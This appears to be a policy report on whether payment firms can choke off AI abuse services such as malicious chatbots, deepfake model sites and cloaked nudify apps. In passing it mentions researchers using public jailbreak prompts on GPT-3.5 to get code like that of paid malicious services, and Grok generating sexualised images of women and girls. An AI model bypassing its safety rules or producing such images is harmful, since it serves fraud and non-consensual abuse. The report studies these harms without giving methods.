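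Sellers posed a greater risk to buyers than payment firms did. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and forum users reported similar experiences. Because these buyers paid in cryptocurrency, they could not dispute the charge as a card customer could.

No service was reported to have closed because of payment problems. The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services for testing, and five of those nine had stopped working by March 2024. Three failed because OpenAI retired the older models they ran on, and two because their websites shut down. WormGPT, which was not among the nine, announced its closure and blamed media pressure. In this small sample, access to a model was a more obvious weak point than access to payment, although the sellers may have thought replacing the model was not worth the effort.

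Free substitutes limit what cutting off payments could achieve. Lin and colleagues found 198 free chatbots with functions similar to those of the paid services on two public hosting platforms, Poe and FlowGPT. Those on FlowGPT had been used about 10,600 times each on average, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots there. The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 publicly available "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety rules, and got code almost identical to some of the code from the paid services.

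New paid services were still appearing in June 2024. But the price and revenue data are from 2023 and from much weaker models, so they are a poor guide to what criminals pay today.

### AI-assisted fraud

A fraudster may pay for an AI tool, but the fraudster's income comes from the victim. The tool is a minor expense. A WormGPT subscription, for example, was advertised at €109 a month. A fraudster who loses one tool can use another, so targeting the account that receives the victim's money is more promising.

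The Fraudster's Trilemma, by He and Loh, suggests why such accounts might be scarce. It argues that an organised group can't combine large, rapid attacks with low costs and many separate places to cash out. Fake user accounts become cheaper as the group grows, because the same scripts and devices can run thousands of them. But each merchant account, bank card or "money mule" (a person who receives stolen money for someone else) needs its own recruitment or identity check. A group that wants to profit at scale therefore reuses a few of these.

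Grab's records fit this pattern. In one incident in 2025, thousands of fake accounts took trips paid for largely with promotional codes, and a few hundred drivers collected the fares. Only about 16% of the users who used a promotion on a given day were confirmed fraudsters, so He and Loh looked for drivers with an unusually high share of promotional trips.

An example with invented numbers shows how their score works. Suppose that 10% of all trips use a promotion, the average driver makes 100 trips, and one driver has 90 promotional trips out of 100. The method first moves that driver's share halfway towards the average, from 90% to 50%, to guard against flukes among drivers with few trips. It then divides the remaining gap of 40 percentage points by the variation expected from chance, √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 3 points, which gives a score of about 13.

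With a threshold of 10, the method picked out 84 drivers on one day at the peak of the incident. It flagged 3,650 of their passengers, including 3,322 of the 3,337 known fraudsters, so 91% of the flagged passengers were known fraudsters. In a second incident, involving stolen credit cards, fewer than ten merchants collected the money.

These results support the claim that cash-out is harder to expand than the attack, but they come from two incidents that Grab had already discovered, so they may leave out groups that escaped notice by spreading their money more widely. He and Loh also concede that the constraint weakens where criminals can convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money with few checks.

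Neither incident involved AI misuse, so applying the trilemma to AI-assisted fraud is an inference. If AI makes it cheaper to write to victims or imitate a relative's voice, it reduces a cost that was already falling with scale. The accounts that receive the money would then matter even more, unless AI also helps criminals pass identity checks. Losing card payments may also harm a fraudster less than it harmed a spam shop, because a fraudster can talk a frightened victim through an unfamiliar payment method.

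### Free and downloadable models

Payment pressure has the fewest payments to target when people run a free model on their own computers. In data from October 2022 to May 2026, Wang and colleagues identified 23,947 image models on eight sharing sites whose descriptions advertised uses that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. They counted different versions and copies separately.

The total covers far more than abuse of real people. Three-quarters of the models offered sexual or nude content, which can be legal, and over a third may have infringed intellectual property. The researchers classed 935 models as imitating real people and 1,105 as made for sexual content involving minors.

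Some developers earn money from these models. Wang and colleagues extracted 1,393 external links from the descriptions of 5,405 models. About 43% of the links led to platforms where users pay for access, such as Patreon and Ko-fi, and some developers asked for donations through PayPal or Alipay. One gave away a basic model and sold the full version on Patreon. Another advertised custom training and sold models and images through a Ko-fi page that showed over 3,000 payments.

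The largest connected group had 668 models on three sharing sites, almost all linked to the same two online documents. One was a form where customers could request a model from a priced list of 649 characters and art styles. The other listed 914 completed commissions. A developer who sells commissions this way might earn less from new ones after losing access to Patreon or PayPal.

The existing files would remain in circulation. Wang and colleagues found 997 models that Civitai, a major sharing site, had removed but that people could still reach through an archive called CivArchive. Anyone who has already downloaded a model can also keep using it without paying.

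Some people use these models through an online service instead of running them at home. Runware, which runs image models for customers over the internet, offered 3,928 of the models in the study. Customers pay Runware instead of needing a powerful computer of their own, so even the use of a free model can involve a business that depends on payment services.

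## Attempts to cut AI abuse services off from payment

Nobody has yet compared AI abuse services that lost access to payment with similar services that kept it, as researchers did for spam merchants. The evidence comes from individual cases, and in most of them several things changed at once.

### The attorneys general's letter

On 22 August 2025 the attorneys general of 44 states and three US territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay about nonconsensual sexual deepfakes (State Attorneys General, 2025). They asked each company to describe how it found sellers of deepfake tools and content and stopped them taking payments, and to commit to doing more. They wanted the companies to search for such sellers as well as act on reports. They began by acknowledging the companies' free speech rights under the First Amendment, and they set no deadline.

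Mastercard told the trade publication Payments Dive that it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated specific cases it saw or heard about. The other five companies did not immediately comment, and none of the six appears to have published a reply to the letter since.

Visa did address the subject at its shareholder meeting in January 2026. Todd Russ, Oklahoma's state treasurer, presented a proposal for a report on how Visa manages the risk that its products help to sell deepfakes. According to the transcript, *Annual General Meeting* (2026), Russ said that sellers of AI-generated child abuse material used hidden links to take Visa payments, and that Visa had told investors it didn't make moral judgments in its policies. Julie Rottenberg, Visa's general counsel and a recipient of the attorneys general's letter, replied that Visa already prohibited illegal activity and monitored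 its network for it. The proposal won 8.09% of the vote, according to *Report on Online Sexual Exploitation at VISA INC*, an entry in the database of the investor network PRI.

The attorneys general praised payment firms that had already acted. One of their examples was the case of Civitai, a model-sharing site that had lost its card processor three months before their letter, so the letter can't have caused that loss. Payment firms may have closed other accounts since then without announcing it.

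In a later campaign against illegal e-cigarettes, the California Attorney General and other officials wrote to nine payment firms in 2026 and asked them to respond within 15 days. Weeks later, Mastercard reminded acquiring banks to follow the rules on vaping products and to have "robust controls", according to a letter from its general counsel to trade groups (Hall, 2026). The timing suggests that the officials' letter prompted the reminder, but doesn't prove it. There has been no comparable public notice to banks about nudify services.

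### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai's users pay for "Buzz", a currency they spend to generate images. In May 2025 the site banned all models of real people, and press reports attributed the ban to payment processors. Civitai's own notices largely support this, although its processor at the time left anyway.

Civitai (2025) says that payment processors told it that January to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. It tried narrower rules first. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes how Civitai banned incest, self-harm and some fetish content, and ended earnings from the likenesses of real people. This didn't satisfy the processor, and in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai told users that cards would stop working on that date, then added that the processor had left a day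 early.

Civitai banned content depicting real people on 22 May, after it had already lost its old processor. Its *Policy Update* (2025) calls the ban a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners", meaning possible replacements. The company also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law signed that week that criminalises publishing intimate images without consent. Civitai had a motive to blame outsiders for a rule its users would dislike, and it never named the processor. But its account fits the spam study's reasoning about the difficulty of switching processors, since few would take such a site and those that might could set conditions.

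Civitai expected to accept cards again within a month, but it took nearly five, and cards then worked only on Civitai Green, a separate site without sexual content, where Stripe handled the payments. The main site meanwhile experimented with gift cards and cryptocurrency. The number of users buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The loss of cards probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because Civitai had also banned some of its content in the same period and had urged users to stock up on Buzz before the cut-off, which would have reduced later purchases.

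The pressure also affected people who paid nothing. In October Civitai stopped users from spending free credits on sexual images, partly to meet payment processors' requirements.

Many of the banned models remained available elsewhere. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used their list to find over 5,000 of these on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. Civitai users organised the copying on Discord, a chat service, and gave the files names such as "Test model" to hide their purpose. They also built a website where anyone could look up a deleted model and find its new link.

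On those figures, roughly a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face. If users saved the most popular models first, the ban removed much less than nine-tenths of what people had been using. Hugging Face had no explicit rule against models of real people. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that a later study by the non-profit AI Forensics found tools for sexual deepfakes still available there.

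Other Civitai users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site that also relies on payment processors. In July 2025 Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Pursuing each new host resembles the campaign that nearly closed the trade in pirated software. This approach works less well against Hugging Face, where people can download the copied files without paying anyone. Nobody has measured whether any of these changes reduced the number of abusive images people made.

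### MrDeepFakes and Grok

MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025 after losing a service provider. The closure is sometimes grouped with these cases, but there is no evidence that the provider was a payment firm. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* could not establish which provider it was. The site's loss of data fits a hosting or storage company better than a payment processor, but this is a guess. The site was also under pressure from journalists, and the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier.

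*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines how the closure and the new law affected three other websites, using 48 weeks of posts up to September 2025. To estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without these events, the researchers combined figures for other kinds of pornography on the same sites, weighted to match the trend in deepfakes before these events. Actual activity stayed at or above that estimate on all three sites, and requests for new deepfakes rose.

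The study can't separate the effects of the closure and the law. On one of the sites, activity had also begun to rise before either event, so something else may have contributed. Still, the results don't support the idea that closing the best-known site reduced the total. Two of the three sites already held more deepfake posts than MrDeepFakes did, so its users had other established sites to use.

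Prosecutors have since seized sites directly, which requires no help from a payment firm. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that Manhattan's district attorney seized 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people in September 2026. Federal agencies had seized two domains in June.

The social network X, which has a built-in chatbot called Grok, is a much larger merchant. In December 2025 X users had Grok generate thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. In January 2026 X itself decided to limit the image tool to paying users, so it now earned money from the people who could still use it. This connected payment firms directly to the abuse, but no card network or processor appears to have cut X off.

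A processor could drop a nudify site without affecting anyone else, but closing X's merchant account would have affected every subscriber, including the many who paid for other features. Payment firms may have raised the matter privately, but the public pressure came from governments. A letter from the advocacy group UltraViolet (2026) notes that 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI, Grok's developer, and that California opened an investigation. Virginia and Oregon later sued SpaceX, now xAI's owner, according to Sherman's *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026).

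### Nudify services inside ordinary apps

In November 2026 WIRED exposed a network of more than 400 connected apps and domains that hid nudify tools. According to *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026), the apps posed as pet portrait makers, language tutors or fitness coaches. Once installed, each app sent a server the user's language, an identifier and information about how the user had found the app. The server's reply determined whether the app showed its advertised features or a generator of sexual images.

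One apparent trigger was clicking an advertisement for sexual deepfakes on Facebook or Instagram. App-store reviewers wouldn't arrive that way, so they would probably see only the harmless version. Spam shops had similarly tried to keep out test buyers. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes WIRED's finding that users could pay with Apple Pay and Google Pay.

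Researchers found 27 related apps in Google's store, with over 350,000 downloads. Google had removed most of them before WIRED contacted it. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED sent it details, and said the developers had replaced the approved content with pornography. Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts. Similar apps and advertisements were still appearing when WIRED finished its work.

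Apple had tightened its rules in October, before WIRED published. The new guidelines explicitly ban nudify apps, including those that hide the feature during review. Apple's announcement said its rules already prohibited pornography and hidden features, so the change mostly clarified the existing ban. Tsai, a software developer, argues that app review can't prevent developers from hiding features this way, and that Apple can only punish them afterwards.

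Whether the app stores are a second payment chokepoint depends on how much a removal hurts the seller. The two main stores are more concentrated than the spam trade's banks were, and they take up to 30% of payments made inside apps, according to Android Authority. But the network in WIRED's investigation sometimes published dozens of apps a week. For such an operator, losing one app is more like a spammer losing a one-dollar domain than losing a merchant account, which was harder to replace.

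The account that receives the money would be harder to replace, especially if Apple or Google linked all the apps that paid into it and kept the unpaid balance. The public evidence doesn't show how many such accounts the network had. When the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found nudify apps with $122 million in lifetime revenue, neither Apple nor Google would say what it did with income from apps that broke its rules.

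Apple and Google collect the money themselves when a customer uses their in-app billing, but Apple Pay and Google Pay usually pass a card payment to the seller's own processor, so the seller also depends on an acquiring bank. If WIRED's description is exact, a test purchase could identify that bank, which could then close the seller's account even if the seller kept publishing new apps.

Enforcement would still leave many ordinary apps that people can misuse. Indicator reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could make sexual images of real people. Their developers advertise these apps as a way to make friends laugh, and many customers may use them only for that.

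San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, has tried to hold app stores responsible. In July 2026 he demanded that Apple remove eight nudify apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* reports a possible penalty of $25,000 per violation and says the legal argument rests partly on the companies' share of the revenue. Apple removed three of the apps and began closing the developers' accounts. Google said it had already deleted hundreds of apps with such features.

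### What the law requires of payment firms

The Take It Down Act does little to regulate payments. It requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, but that duty covers only sites that host users' content or mainly publish such images, not card processors.

California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, allows claims against those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the making or sharing of sexual deepfakes. It covers companies that keep providing a necessary service to a sexual deepfake site after receiving evidence of what the site does. The law doesn't single out payment firms, but a processor that ignored a well-documented warning about a nudify site would seem to fall within it. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

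The UK's Online Safety Act places its main duties on websites, apps and search engines. If a service breaks these duties, the regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to order other companies, including payment firms, to stop dealing with it. This is slower than the American system for blocking gambling payments because it requires an order against a particular service, but payment firms get a clear instruction.

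IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports a British government amendment, announced in April 2026, that would make it a crime to supply nudify tools. The ban would help payment firms even if it didn't mention them, because card networks already forbid sales that are illegal where they take place.

American regulators can also act against a payment processor for taking on a harmful merchant. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against the processor Nuvei. PYMNTS's *Nuvei Case Turns Chargebacks Into an FTC Warning Sign* (2026) reports that this case and another that month brought closer scrutiny of how processors approve merchants, including how carefully they look at chargebacks, which are card payments reversed after a customer disputes them.

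Nuvei is a useful comparison but not a precedent for AI abuse, because chargebacks help identify merchants that cheat their customers. A nudify site's customer usually gets what they paid for and has a strong reason not to complain, while the person in the photograph has no transaction to dispute. A processor that relied on chargebacks could therefore serve such a site for years without a warning.

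### Censorship and safeguards

Pressure on payment firms can lead to the removal of far more than abusive content. According to Civitai, the demands it faced covered all sexual content, most of which involved no real person. Processors have also applied their rules inconsistently. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that Stripe handled payments for sites that people used to make sexual images of real people, while it refused to serve legal sex workers.

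In July 2025, two online game shops restricted sexual games after Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, complained to payment companies about games depicting rape and incest. Valve removed some sexual games from its shop, Steam. Itch.io, a smaller shop for independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including games that nobody had complained about. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, but Valve said processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's brand. Developers whose games disappeared could not easily tell who had made the decision or where to challenge it.

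Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* (2026) adds the practical difficulty that a processor handling a payment for "digital content" knows almost nothing about what the customer bought, and finding out could mean intrusive monitoring. The article also gives the usual reply that payment firms already refuse whole lines of business, such as cannabis and online gambling. This shows that the firms are not neutral, but it gives no reason to trust their judgment about which images or games should be available.

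US policy has meanwhile moved against refusals based on reputation. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "fair banking". It told regulators to stop citing reputational risk when pressing banks to drop customers, and to look for banks that had refused lawful businesses for political or religious reasons. Banks can still refuse illegal sales under the order, but they have less freedom to drop a lawful business over bad publicity.

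Limiting payment interventions to clearly illegal services would answer much of the objection. A site that advertises undressing real people without their consent is a much easier case than a general image generator or a game with a disturbing plot. But the law isn't equally clear everywhere. In the United States, publishing the images such a site produces is a federal crime, but selling the tool that makes them may not be.

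Sellers also need to know what they are accused of. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, on a notice that ended a developer's account for misleading behaviour without citing an app, date or screenshot. Shoemaker says the reviewers who deal with a developer now also decide whether to close the account, which a separate fraud team used to do. An appeal to the same reviewers would be unlikely to change the decision.

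The complaints against spam merchants are a better model, because they were based on a test purchase and the bank could contest them. For a nudify service, the equivalent evidence might be a payment record and a test using a photograph of someone who has consented. The seller would receive both, and someone outside the original investigation would hear any appeal.

An appeal takes time, which helps an operator that can publish dozens of new apps in a week. A payment processor could suspend payments and hold the seller's money until the appeal is over. But even a temporary suspension can badly damage a lawful business, so the appeal would need a short deadline.
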